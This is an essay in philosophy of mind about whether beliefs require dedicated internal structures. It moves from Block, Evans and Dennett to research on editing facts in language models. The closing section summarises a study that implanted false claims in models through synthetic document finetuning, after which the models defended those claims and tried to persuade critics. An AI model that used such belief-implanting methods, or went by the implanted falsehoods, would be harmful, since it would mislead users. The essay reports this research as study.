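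What a system knows can also be evidence about its mechanism. Kirsh (1983), in *Representation and Rationality*, argues that a system's knowledge limits what its mechanism could be like, even though we shouldn't expect one functional state for each thing it knows. For example, a machine that can multiply any two small numbers must have parts whose behaviour depends on both numbers, but there are many ways to build such parts.

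The cerebroscope's readings are informative only because investigators have already worked out what earlier subjects believed and can assume that the next subject's brain is much like the brains of those earlier subjects. With a machine of unfamiliar design, investigators must base their first interpretation on something other than a record of its internal states.

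## Same behaviour, different insides: the lookup table and the hundred sentences

Investigators who meet a machine of unfamiliar design usually have to start with its behaviour. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that behaviour doesn't settle what a system thinks, because two systems could behave alike in all actual and possible circumstances and still differ in their thoughts. His example is an imaginary machine that converses sensibly on any subject and, in his view, doesn't think at all.

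Block's target was the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He first repaired the idea, because judges are too easy to fool. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had shown this with a program of two hundred lines that looked for key words, so that "My father is afraid of everybody" might bring the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore dropped the judge and defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He chose the word "capacity" to include people who are paralysed or would rather not talk. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason, not being clever.

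### A conversation from a table

Only finitely many strings of sentences are short enough to type in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers who go through them all and keep those that read as conversations in which one party always responds sensibly. To give that party a consistent personality, they might choose the replies Block's Aunt Bertha would give. They record the results on tape.

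A questioner types sentence A. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the questioner types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. A version that needs less storage uses a branching tree, with one reply to each remark at each point.

Suppose the questioner asks whether it is raining and the machine prints "I haven't looked out since lunch." If he then asks what was for lunch, the machine follows the branch for that question and prints the reply stored there, without consulting any belief about lunch. Its replies are consistent and often follow from one another, but only because the programmers made them that way.

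The table grows very quickly. Block took an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, supposed "utterly arbitrarily" that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed a hundred sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. The tree is smaller because it needs only one reply to each remark. Suppose that the two parties take turns and that the questioner can choose among *N* remarks each time. For a conversation of *k* exchanges, the number of stored replies is

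*N + N² + … + Nᵏ*

The last term makes up nearly all of this sum, so each further exchange multiplies the size of the table by about *N*. The figures below use Block's 10¹⁵ remarks and, for comparison, a questioner limited to a thousand.

| Exchanges | Replies if *N* = 10¹⁵ | Replies if *N* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ | 10³ |
| 2 | 10³⁰ | 10⁶ |
| 6 | 10⁹⁰ | 10¹⁸ |
| 27 | 10⁴⁰⁵ | 10⁸¹ |
| 50 | 10⁷⁵⁰ | 10¹⁵⁰ |

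The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. With Block's figure, the table has more entries than that by the sixth exchange, about seven minutes into the hour. With a thousand possible remarks per exchange, it exceeds that number at the twenty-seventh.

Block thinks such a machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but his play is no evidence that he is good at chess. Block thinks the machine would be just as unintelligent even if its tape had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to copy, because it would still only match strings. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

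Block would still count Martians as intelligent if they turned out to process information in a rich way that was quite different from ours. He admits that he can't say what the required richness is. But we can see that a definition of life is wrong if it counts paper clips as alive, even if we don't have a better definition.

Philosophers often treat the case as a knockdown objection to the Turing test, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's argument, holding that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than the nature of its processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. One obvious shortcoming is that a tape recorded last year contains nothing about this morning's news. Block replies that a castaway could be equally ignorant and still think. He also extends the design to a robot. If its senses register only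 limited detail, as a newspaper photograph has a limited number of dots, it can receive only finitely many different inputs in a given time, and programmers could in principle prepare a movement for each.

### The body run from Mars

In *Sense and Content* (1983), the philosopher Christopher Peacocke split such a robot into two parts. A human-looking body without a brain radios everything its senses register to a computer on Mars. The computer holds a vast but finite list of conditionals specifying what a typical human would do given any past history and present stimulation. It looks up the one that applies and sends back a signal that moves the limbs. The body ducks when someone throws a ball at it and sulks when someone insults it.

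An interpreter who knew only the body's conduct would assign it beliefs and desires and predict its behaviour very well. Peacocke used the case to argue against the view that fitting such an interpretation is enough for having beliefs and desires.

One reply is that the interpreter should have treated the body and the computer together as the thinker. But together they are Block's robot with its parts far apart, so anyone who denies that the robot has thoughts will deny that the pair does. The separation also raises another problem. If a skilled human operator replaces the computer, somebody is certainly thinking, but the thoughts belong to the operator, who may be bored while making the body duck and sulk. The body behaves the same way in both cases, so we can't tell from its behaviour whether there are any thoughts behind it, or whose they are.

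### Could a real machine be a table?

No one will ever build Block's machine if it needs more parts than there are atoms. Dennett, who commented on an early version of the argument at a conference in 1978, proposed defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that avoids such an explosion in the number of parts. The lookup table would not count as intelligent under that definition.

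Block answers that this concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what goes on inside. He adds that "averts" is ambiguous. If it means avoiding exponential growth altogether, human beings may not qualify, since our brains may only put it off for long enough. If it means putting it off, a cleverly compressed table might qualify as well. Other peculiar mechanisms wouldn't grow exponentially at all. For example, a small man inside a robot's head, who reads only Chinese, could have a Chinese manual that describes your psychology. When someone asks the robot for its favourite philosopher, he works out that you would make the noise "Heraclitus" and has the robot make it. Block thinks the robot doesn't understand the question, but he acknowledges that he hasn't fully argued for this.

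He also insists that his machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That is a fair reply to anyone who offers a definition, but it is less help to an investigator who wants to know whether an actual machine is a lookup table. For her, the arithmetic is good evidence that the machine is not one. A network with a trillion weights cannot store the 10³⁰ replies that Block's figures require for two exchanges. If it responds sensibly over many turns to whatever people type, it must be reusing the same parts in different conversations. She can conclude this from its behaviour and size, without tracing its connections.

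But she has excluded only one mechanism. Block suggests that a machine could match ordinary people, who ramble and lose track of the conversation, by combining fairly small trees with tricks like Weizenbaum's. Her own tests also cover only a tiny fraction of what anyone might say. Physical limits therefore make the table unlikely, but they don't establish what mechanism is there instead. They also don't rule out a table small enough for a person to memorise.

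### Twenty states or a hundred

The philosopher Gareth Evans described such a case in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981). A language has ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, *F* to *O*. Each sentence consists of a predicate followed by a name, so there are a hundred sentences. If *a* names John, *b* names Harry, *F* means "is bald" and *G* means "is happy", then *Fa* means that John is bald and *Gb* means that Harry is happy.

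Two speakers use all hundred sentences in exactly the same way. The first has a separate disposition for each sentence, like a tourist who has memorised a phrase book. The second has twenty dispositions, one for each name and each predicate. We can write a theory of meaning to suit each of them. One is simply a list of a hundred sentences and what they mean. The other has an axiom for each word and a rule for combining them, from which we can derive the meaning of a sentence:

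1. *a* refers to John.
2. *F* is true of something if and only if it is bald.
3. A predicate followed by a name is true if and only if the predicate is true of what the name refers to.
4. Therefore, *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald.

Both theories give the same results for every sentence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* presents this as a central difficulty for anyone who thinks that speakers know a theory of their language, since many sets of axioms yield the same theorems. Quine raised a similar objection to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1970. He asked what makes one set of rules the set that speakers follow, if several sets fit what they say and they cannot state the rules themselves.

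Evans answered that a disposition, in the sense he needed, is a state that causally explains a regularity in what someone does. The second speaker, unlike the first, has a single state that operates whenever she understands a sentence containing *a*. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, explains that the axioms on this view describe a speaker's dispositions, not the contents of her intentional states.

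We can tell the two speakers apart by how they learn. Suppose we teach each of them only the nineteen sentences that contain *a* or *F*. From *Fa* and *Ga*, the second speaker can pick up that *a* contributes John, and from *Fb* that *b* contributes Harry. She will then understand *Gb* and the other eighty sentences she has never heard. The first speaker will have to learn each of those eighty-one sentences separately.

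The effects of injury are evidence too. If an injury destroys the second speaker's state for *a*, she loses ten sentences together, everything she could say about John. If an injury destroys one of the first speaker's states, she loses only one sentence. If the first speaker lost ten sentences at random, the chance that all ten would share a name or a predicate would be about one in 865 billion. So a doctor who had never seen a scan of either woman's brain could make a good guess about how each was organised.

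### Davies and the faulty food supply

Martin Davies generalised Evans's idea into the mirror constraint, which says that the causal structure of a speaker's understanding must match the structure of the derivations in a theory of meaning. If the theory uses the same axiom to derive the meanings of *Fa*, *Ga* and *Ha*, then one causal factor must contribute to the speaker's understanding of all three.

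Davies saw that patterns of loss don't guarantee that a speaker has a state for each word. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) discusses an example in which a speaker has stored all hundred sentence meanings separately, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Each row and column shares a nutrient supply, and its cells die if that supply fails. She can therefore lose every sentence about John at once, although she has no state responsible for his name, *a*. Davies attributed this to the supply's not being sensitive to the information in the cells, so he also looked at how speakers revise meanings. If *a* comes to name a different man, a speaker with a state for *a* can change that state and understand all ten sentences in the new way. The woman with the grid can't do this, because the cells for those sentences share only a nutrient supply.

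Revision can distinguish even theories that are almost the same. The word-by-word theory has twenty-one axioms, including the rule of combination, but we could build that rule into each of the ten predicate axioms and have only twenty. Davies asked in the title of a 1987 paper whether "a 5% difference" could matter. Suppose everybody begins to use *Fa* to deny that John is bald, and likewise for all the other sentences. A speaker with one state for the combining rule has to change only that state, while a speaker who has the rule in every predicate has to make ten changes.

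*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* doubts that this solves the problem, because Davies hasn't ruled out a mechanism like the food supply that also imitates revision. The worry is reasonable, but each such mechanism has to reproduce more of the pattern. One that made the right changes to the right sentences for every possible revision would be hard to distinguish from a state that carries information about *a*.

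Evans called such states tacit knowledge and denied that they were beliefs, because a belief, like the one about rain, can combine with other beliefs and desires to serve any number of projects. Wright contrasts a person who believes that a food is poisonous, and who may warn her family or keep some for an enemy, with a rat that only avoids a food that once made it sick. The second speaker's state for *a* is more like the rat's, since it only helps her speak and understand this language.

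Wright also objects that matching causal structure might show only that a speaker responds to the *shapes* of sentences and has no state that concerns reference. The philosopher Alexander Miller replies that a theory that has to deliver the right meanings is a theory of meaning, however it is worded. Even if he is right, the hundred sentences show only that ascribing an understanding of individual words can depend on causal structure. They don't show that each belief needs a state of its own, because the states in question aren't beliefs.

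### Landmarks in a language model

Davies concluded in 1990 that a neural network couldn't have tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that current language models can have it. She illustrates Davies's requirements for tacit knowledge with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

First, the inputs and outputs must be about something, which here they are by ordinary linguistic convention. Second, the network must be causally systematic, meaning that the same component is at work whenever the network gets from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower to "Paris", however the sentence is worded. Third, all those sentences must share a property that engages the component. Budding contrasts this with a network that has memorised every sentence separately. Both networks might complete the same sentences correctly,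 but intervening on the shared component would change all the answers about the Eiffel Tower, while intervening on one memorised path would change only one. She uses deliberate damage here as Evans used accidental loss.

Davies thought networks would fail the last requirement. In the systems he had in mind, the pattern of activity for "coffee" differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so no single property is present whenever the input is about coffee. Budding replies that similarity is enough. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar embeddings. She proposes that a network meets the requirement if inputs with similar meanings have similar embeddings and therefore go through similar processing.

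This weakens the requirement, because closeness comes in degrees and two neighbouring inputs could still take different routes. Budding grants that it is hard to confirm whether the routes are the same. Her evidence, which she calls preliminary, comes from experiments in which researchers altered one stored fact and found that the model's answers to paraphrases changed too. Davies also defined systematicity relative to a particular pattern, so a single model could be systematic about famous landmarks but have merely memorised a museum's opening hours. Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge should be called "knowledge". If she is right, it gives a causal explanation of why a model's answers are coherent, which the answers alone don't provide.

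### Dennett and the early queen

Dennett thought it was a mistake to look for an inner state behind each belief. He distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. We take the physical stance when we predict from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. We take the design stance when we assume that it will work as its designers intended, for example that an alarm clock will ring at the time we set. We take the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, to be a believer is simply to be a system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively from the intentional stance.

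Dennett's best-known example came from a conversation with the designer of a chess program, who complained that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. Dennett observed that this was useful to know, since an opponent could count on chasing the queen round the board. Yet the rival program contained no instruction or stored sentence saying to move the queen out early. Its early queen moves resulted from many other features working together.

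Fodor took up the example in *Psychosemantics* (1987). He agreed that a program needn't contain a statement of every principle it follows, but held that it must contain representations of what it applies those principles to, such as the queen's current position. So the example refutes the view that every attitude we usefully ascribe has its own inner sentence, but not the weaker view that thinking requires some inner representations.

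In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that beliefs and desires are real patterns in what people do, not mere fictions. He proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing the data bit by bit. A picture of 900 dots, each black or white, takes 900 bits to list in full. If the picture is a set of stripes with nine dots wrong, we can instead state the rule for the stripes and list the nine errors, at about ten bits each. This description is shorter, so the stripes are a real pattern even though they don't fit perfectly. Two interpreters may find different patterns in one person's behaviour and accept different errors, and Dennett saw no need for a deeper fact that would settle which of them is right.

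Suppose that one chess program brings its queen out because its scoring method overvalues active pieces, and another because it plays the first eight moves from a stored list. The same short description fits both openings. Once an opponent plays a move that isn't on the list, the description may fail for the second program but not for the first. Dennett can accept this, because his patterns include what a system would do in new positions. But like the finder of the arithmetic machine, someone who relies on the intentional stance is making an assumption about a mechanism she ignores. Dennett himself concedes that some mechanisms wouldn't do when he requires that a system avert a combinatorial explosion.

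### A replica with no past

Davidson asked for a different causal fact. His "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987) gives the full version of his thought experiment about a physical replica that has no thoughts. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him. This Swampman walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and returns their greetings in English. It moves into his house and appears to write articles on radical interpretation, and nobody can tell it apart from him.

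Davidson says that the replica can't *recognise* his friends, because it never met them. He says it also can't mean what he means by "house", because it never learned the word in any setting that would have given it that meaning. Yet the replica's internal processing is exactly as rich as Davidson's was. It should easily meet Block's standard, since Block didn't think it mattered whether his machine came from programmers or from an accident.

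In "Turing's Test" (1990), Davidson applied the same idea to machines. He objected that the judge in the test can see only typed words. She may work out how the words relate to one another, but to know what they are about, she would have to see what in the world the machine is responding to. He also held that thinking about things requires a history of dealing with them. Neither requirement means that the judge has to look inside the machine.

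Many people find it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts when he asks for a glass of water and drinks it. They can object that Davidson's verdict seems to make thought start gradually, as Swampman meets more things, without any moment when his brain starts to work differently. Davidson could accept that as no stranger than a child's learning to talk. But his requirement means that an interpreter who knows all of Swampman's behaviour, but doesn't know that lightning created him, will credit him with thoughts he doesn't have.

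A system's history with the world also can't always be separated from its internals. The programmers of Block's robot fixed everything it would ever say before it encountered any houses. If it then walked among houses for ten years, an observer might wrongly conclude that it had learned the word "house" from them. To discover the mistake, the observer would have to learn where the robot's replies come from, which is partly a question about how it works.

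### Requiring a structure and knowing it

A banknote is genuine only if the right authority printed it. A shopkeeper can tell that a note is genuine without knowing how the presses work or what is in the ink, because notes that look and feel like it nearly always come from that authority. But if a forger printed it, she was mistaken, however carefully she looked.

Content may work in the same way. It may require some causal structure to exist, while someone who assigns content needs only good reason to think the structure is there. A critic who says "You don't know how it works, so you can't know what it means" confuses what a system needs in order to have content with what we need to know in order to find out what that content is. But it still matters whether the structure exists. If a surgeon found only a radio receiver in a talkative stranger's skull, most of us would no longer think the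 stranger meant what he said.

How much an interpreter has to know depends on what content requires. If it requires only that a system isn't a table, the system's size and a few long conversations may be enough evidence. To apply Davidson's requirement, she has to know about the system's past. For Evans's speakers, she has to watch them learn, forget or revise, and with a network she may have to intervene. A strict interpretationist would reject all of these requirements, but he must then accept that the body controlled from Mars believes someone has insulted it.

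The answer can also vary with the content being assigned. An interpreter who says that *Fa*, as either of Evans's speakers uses it, means that John is bald is right about both, whatever produces their speech. If she adds that each of them understands *a* as a name for John, she is right only about the woman with twenty dispositions, not the one with a hundred.

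## Storing and changing one belief in a network

Suppose Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, use this example to show that people ordinarily think someone who knows about cars, keys and refrigerators can gain or lose this one belief and keep all the others. They argue that some neural networks have no separate state for each thing they have learned, and conclude that if human minds are networks of this kind, people have no beliefs.

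### Sixteen sentences in one set of weights

Their example was a small network, Network A, which they trained on sixteen sentences about animals, ten true and six false. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each sentence was entered as a string of sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for what it supposedly has.

| Sentence | Animal | Property | Correct output |
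|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Cats have paws | 11001100 | 00110011 | 1 (true) |
| Fish have fins | 11110000 | 00001100 | 1 (true) |
| Cats have fins | 11001100 | 00001100 | 0 (false) |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | 0 (false) |

Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network stored everything it had learned in 68 weights and five biases, 73 numbers in all (a bias is a fixed number added to a unit's weighted sum). It also gave the right answers for two sentences it hadn't been trained on, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

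That success may come from a pattern in the code rather than anything specific to cats. Every property that the true training sentences ascribe to dogs or cats is coded with at least four ones, and every property they ascribe to fish is coded with two. A rule that counted the ones and checked whether the animal was a fish would get all sixteen training sentences and both new sentences right. The network's answers don't show whether it had found this rule.

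Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network, Network B, on the same sentences plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, but no single difference corresponded to the new sentence. They compared this with semantic networks, an older kind of computer model in which each proposition has its own node with labelled links to the concepts in it. Deleting one node from a semantic network removes that proposition and leaves the rest unchanged.

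Their argument runs as follows:

1. Common sense treats beliefs as separate states that have contents and that cause actions and further beliefs. They called this propositional modularity.
2. In networks like A and B, each weight helps to encode many propositions, and no part represents just one.
3. So nothing in such a network could be a belief as common sense conceives of beliefs.
4. If the best account of human memory turns out to be a network of this kind, people have no beliefs, just as there was never any phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off.

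They defended only this conditional conclusion, and acknowledged that someone certain that people have beliefs could use the same conditional to reject the networks as models of the mind.

The argument is most persuasive about inference. The butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. On the commonsense view, there is a fact about whether his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both led him to that conclusion. This applies Davidson's point about the lonely woman and her television to beliefs. In Network A, every answer depends on many weights that are also used for other sentences, and Ramsey and colleagues say that it makes no sense to ask whether one proposition played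 a causal role in producing it.

### Whether a belief needs a place of its own

Some critics doubted that such small networks could model memory, and Dennett was among those who argued that they wouldn't scale up from fifteen or twenty propositions to hundreds of thousands. Language models have since removed most of that doubt, because they answer questions about an enormous number of facts using weights set in training. Dennett's own account of belief suggests a better reply. On this account, if Network A believes that dogs have fur, that belief is a pattern in its behavior, like the chess program's early queen moves, and no particular weight has to encode it.

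Others looked for beliefs in the activations of the network's hidden units. Andy Clark, a philosopher of cognitive science, argued that comparing lists of weights is a mistake, since two networks with different weights may still sort their inputs into similar groups, which appear in these activations. "Dogs have fur" gives Network A's four hidden units the activations 21, 75, 73 and 12, and one could take this pattern as the network's representation of the sentence. Ramsey and colleagues objected to this kind of proposal because the pattern lasts only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas most of us have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials and hardly ever think about it.

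A lasting *disposition* to produce the pattern would avoid that difficulty. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky defended a related idea in 1995, using the space of possible weights. Any setting of Network A's 73 numbers is a point in a 73-dimensional space. The settings that give "true" for "Dogs have fur" fill one region of that space, and those that give "true" for "Fish have eggs" fill another. Networks A and B are both in the first region, so they do have something in common, and a network gains a belief when its weights cross into the region for that belief. But this doesn't help much with Clouseau, because a network can be in both the region for the hotel and the region for the train, and that doesn't show which belief produced the conclusion about the butler.

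A holist can reply that beliefs never had to be separable. If the content of Henry's belief depends on what else he knows about keys and refrigerators, we shouldn't expect to find it in a part that would mean the same thing by itself. Ramsey and colleagues anticipated some of this reply by accepting that a belief may require a substantial network of related beliefs. They claim only that a person can gain or lose the belief alone once the others are in place, so their modularity is compatible with moderate content holism.

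The word "holistic" also has two meanings in this debate. When Ramsey and colleagues describe Network A's information as holistic, they mean that each weight serves many propositions. Content holism concerns what contents depend on, and either kind of holism can occur without the other. A card index with one sentence on each card could contain a theory whose terms have meaning only together, and a network could use the same weights to store sixteen unrelated sentences. So whether a network spreads its information across its weights or stores each fact in a separate place is not evidence for or against content holism.

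The holist still has to explain the Clouseau case. Anyone who agrees with Davidson that acting on a reason differs from merely having it will probably also think that inferring from a belief differs from merely having it. That distinction requires that one of the two beliefs, about the hotel or about the train, can contribute on a given occasion while the other doesn't, though the two needn't be stored in different weights.

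Philosophers disagree about whether common sense requires anything so definite. In a reply to Clark, Stich described the original target as the conception of beliefs embedded in common-sense psychology. Bogdan (2015) denies that common-sense psychology is committed to a definite architecture of the mind, and sees it as a social practice of gathering, using and sharing information about other people. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* makes a point that holds even if Bogdan is wrong: quantum physics doesn't vindicate our everyday ideas about middle-sized objects either, and nobody concludes from this that there are no tables or chairs.

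Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their argument would be seriously undermined if networks turned out to have a hidden code that let someone erase one belief and leave the others alone. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knew the right addresses could still erase only that sentence. They thought it was up to their critics to show that networks were likely to have such a code. About thirty years later, researchers began trying to change single facts in language models.

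### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Suppose that an editor wants a language model to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". One well-known method, called ROME (for Rank-One Model Editing), starts with the question of where in the network the fact is. To answer it, researchers use a procedure called causal tracing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle:

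1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save all its activations. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that stand for "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one point copy in the saved activations from the first run, and let the model compute the rest as usual.

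The more the probability recovers, the more information those activations carry about the fact. A recovery to 0.462 would count as half a recovery. Tracing results averaged over many facts pointed to the early and middle layers. The ROME method therefore edits layer 6 by default in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters and 28 layers.

Each layer contains a block of units that ends in a large grid of weights, *W*. The grid takes in one list of numbers, called a key, and turns it into another, called a value. The method treats this as a kind of memory, in which the key stands for the subject and the value carries information about it. The edit has three steps. The editor runs the model on sentences about the Eiffel Tower and records the key, *k\**, that reaches the grid at the last word of the name. He then searches for a value, *v\**, that would make the later layers produce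 "Rome". Finally, he changes the grid so that it turns *k\** into *v\**. In simplified form, the new grid is

*W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) k\*ᵀ / (k\* · k\*)*

The part in brackets is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the grid now gives. The full method also uses statistics about other keys to limit the damage to them.

The formula shows which other facts the edit will affect. For any other key *k*, the grid's output shifts by that same difference multiplied by *(k\* · k) / (k\* · k\*)*. Suppose that keys had two numbers and the Eiffel Tower's was (3, 4). A subject with the key (4, −3) would not be affected, because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. A subject with the key (4, 3) would get 24/25 of the change. The edit therefore spreads according to how similar the keys are, not according to what the new fact implies. The new fact implies an answer to "Which famous iron tower is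 in Rome?", but the subject of that question is Rome, which may have a quite different key, so the edit may not carry over to it.

If a network stores each fact in a particular place, an edit should work best where tracing finds the fact. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Many of the facts seemed to be outside the layers that editing methods usually change, but the edits still worked. The editing method ROME had an average score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing result for a fact and the success of editing it was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

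They also designed a variant of the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible. In that variant, tracing results were somewhat related to editing success, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

A successful edit shows that a change at one point in a network can control an answer, but not that the fact was stored there. Similarly, a parcel for Paris passes through several sorting offices, and a clerk in any of them can send it to Rome by sticking on a new label, even if the address was never kept in his office. To show the kind of hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues had in mind, an editor would have to be able to change the fact and leave everything else as it should be.

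### Brothers, mothers and record labels

The meaning of "everything else as it should be" is a logical question, and Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) turned it into a test in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. If a model comes to hold that the musician Prince has a brother called Nicholas Carminowe, it should also hold that Nicholas has a brother called Prince. They called these further changes ripple effects. They drew 4,000 edits from an online database of facts, each with roughly 19 to 27 test questions on average, and all the questions were within two steps of the edited fact.

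The results include only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, so the failures can't be due to gaps in what the model knew. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three editing methods on GPT-2, a model from 2019.

| What should hold after the edit | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logical consequences | Prince is Nicholas's brother | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
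| Combinations with facts about the new object | The profession of Prince's brother | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Combinations that lead to the subject | The brother of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Other facts about the subject, unchanged | Prince's mother | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The larger models did better, but the averages over all the tests ranged only from 38% to 66%. The models did well with other names for the same subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", where accuracy was never below 86.8%. They did worst on logical consequences for famous subjects. After ROME edits to GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because a famous subject has so many related facts, and an edit may require the model to change all of them.

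The last row of the table is the most surprising. The model lost more than 60% of the facts in that row, even though the edit gave it no reason to change them. This is likely because the model reads "Prince" before it reads what is being asked about him, so the grid that ROME edited supplies the altered value whether the question is about his brother or his mother.

Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact into the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of changing the weights. This worked much better. On the randomly chosen facts, the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model averaged 48.7% after ROME edits and 82.5% with the prompt. Each method was scored only on the edits it had made successfully, so the comparison isn't perfectly even, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

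These results are dated, since every model in the study is from early 2023 or before. It is also unclear what counts as a correct ripple effect, and newer models don't resolve this. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, did somebody move it, or did Gustave Eiffel build it there? Is there now an empty space beside the Seine? Quine would have expected this, since logic allows several ways of adjusting other beliefs to fit a surprising statement. Hase returned to the problem with other co-authors in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), which sets out twelve open problems. One is that some edits have many unknown consequences. Another group concerns the assumption that language models have editable beliefs at all.

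### Longer answers and deeper beliefs

The editing methods had looked much better on the simpler question of whether the model gives the new answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed that even this success was partly a product of the tests. They collected 19,249 ordinary quiz questions and used six editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers. Edited versions of Llama-2-7b-chat then answered an average of 38.5% correctly, compared with the success rates of about 96% reported in earlier work.

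The drop came mainly from the change in scoring, because the older method gave about 96% on these questions too. The older method supplied the correct words so far at every step. If the answer was "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a model that got the first word wrong was still given "Wilhelm" before it predicted the second. The older method also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hid any later mistakes. When left to finish by itself, one edited model named Röntgen and then kept repeating his name. Another said that April Fools' Day ends on "April 1st", as its editor wanted, and then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

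When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 successive edits to the same model, the average success rate fell to about 10%. New edits disrupted earlier ones, and the models also lost most of their answers to unrelated questions. The study didn't test whether the consequences of an edit followed, but it affects how we read the tests that did. Cohen and colleagues had accepted an answer if the right name appeared anywhere in the first twenty tokens, which would count some rambling answers as correct.

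Researchers were still working on the problem when *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) appeared. It cites a method that uses logical rules to extend an edit to its consequences. In effect, the editor works out what follows from the new fact, so the result may be little evidence of whether the model could have done so.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked directly whether models believe the facts that researchers implant in them. They tested 24 false claims, of four kinds:

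- events after the end of the model's training data, such as Indonesia's withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries;
- earlier events that could have happened but didn't, such as a golfer's turning down a move to a new league;
- technical claims that sound plausible, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane;
- plain falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

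Each claim was expanded into a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it is true, with background and implications. This settles some questions that editing the claim alone leaves open. For example, a model that learns the false law of gravity can also learn what happens to the length of the year.

They then compared three ways of implanting the claim in Llama 3.3 70B. The first was to put a persuasive text in the prompt. The second was to apply AlphaEdit, a recent relative of ROME, to the description clause by clause. The third was synthetic document finetuning. Another language model wrote 40,000 documents set in the imaginary world, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, and the researchers trained Llama further on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

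One of the false claims was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see how far it had spread, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so the budget should change too. They also challenged the claim by telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, or by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

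AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the rest. Editing clause by clause may have put it at a disadvantage, since other methods cope poorly with many edits. The prompted model used the claim in its code and its estimates, but often abandoned it when challenged. The model trained on the documents used most of the claims in all three kinds of task and maintained them in argument, sometimes trying to persuade its opponent. Only the plain falsehoods were fragile. A second model, Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before it answers, seldom changed its answer when told to think critically for longer. In one case it noted that 350°F is the common advice and still settled on 450°F. The scores exclude answers that the judge, another language model, found ambiguous, so they may overstate how decided the models were.

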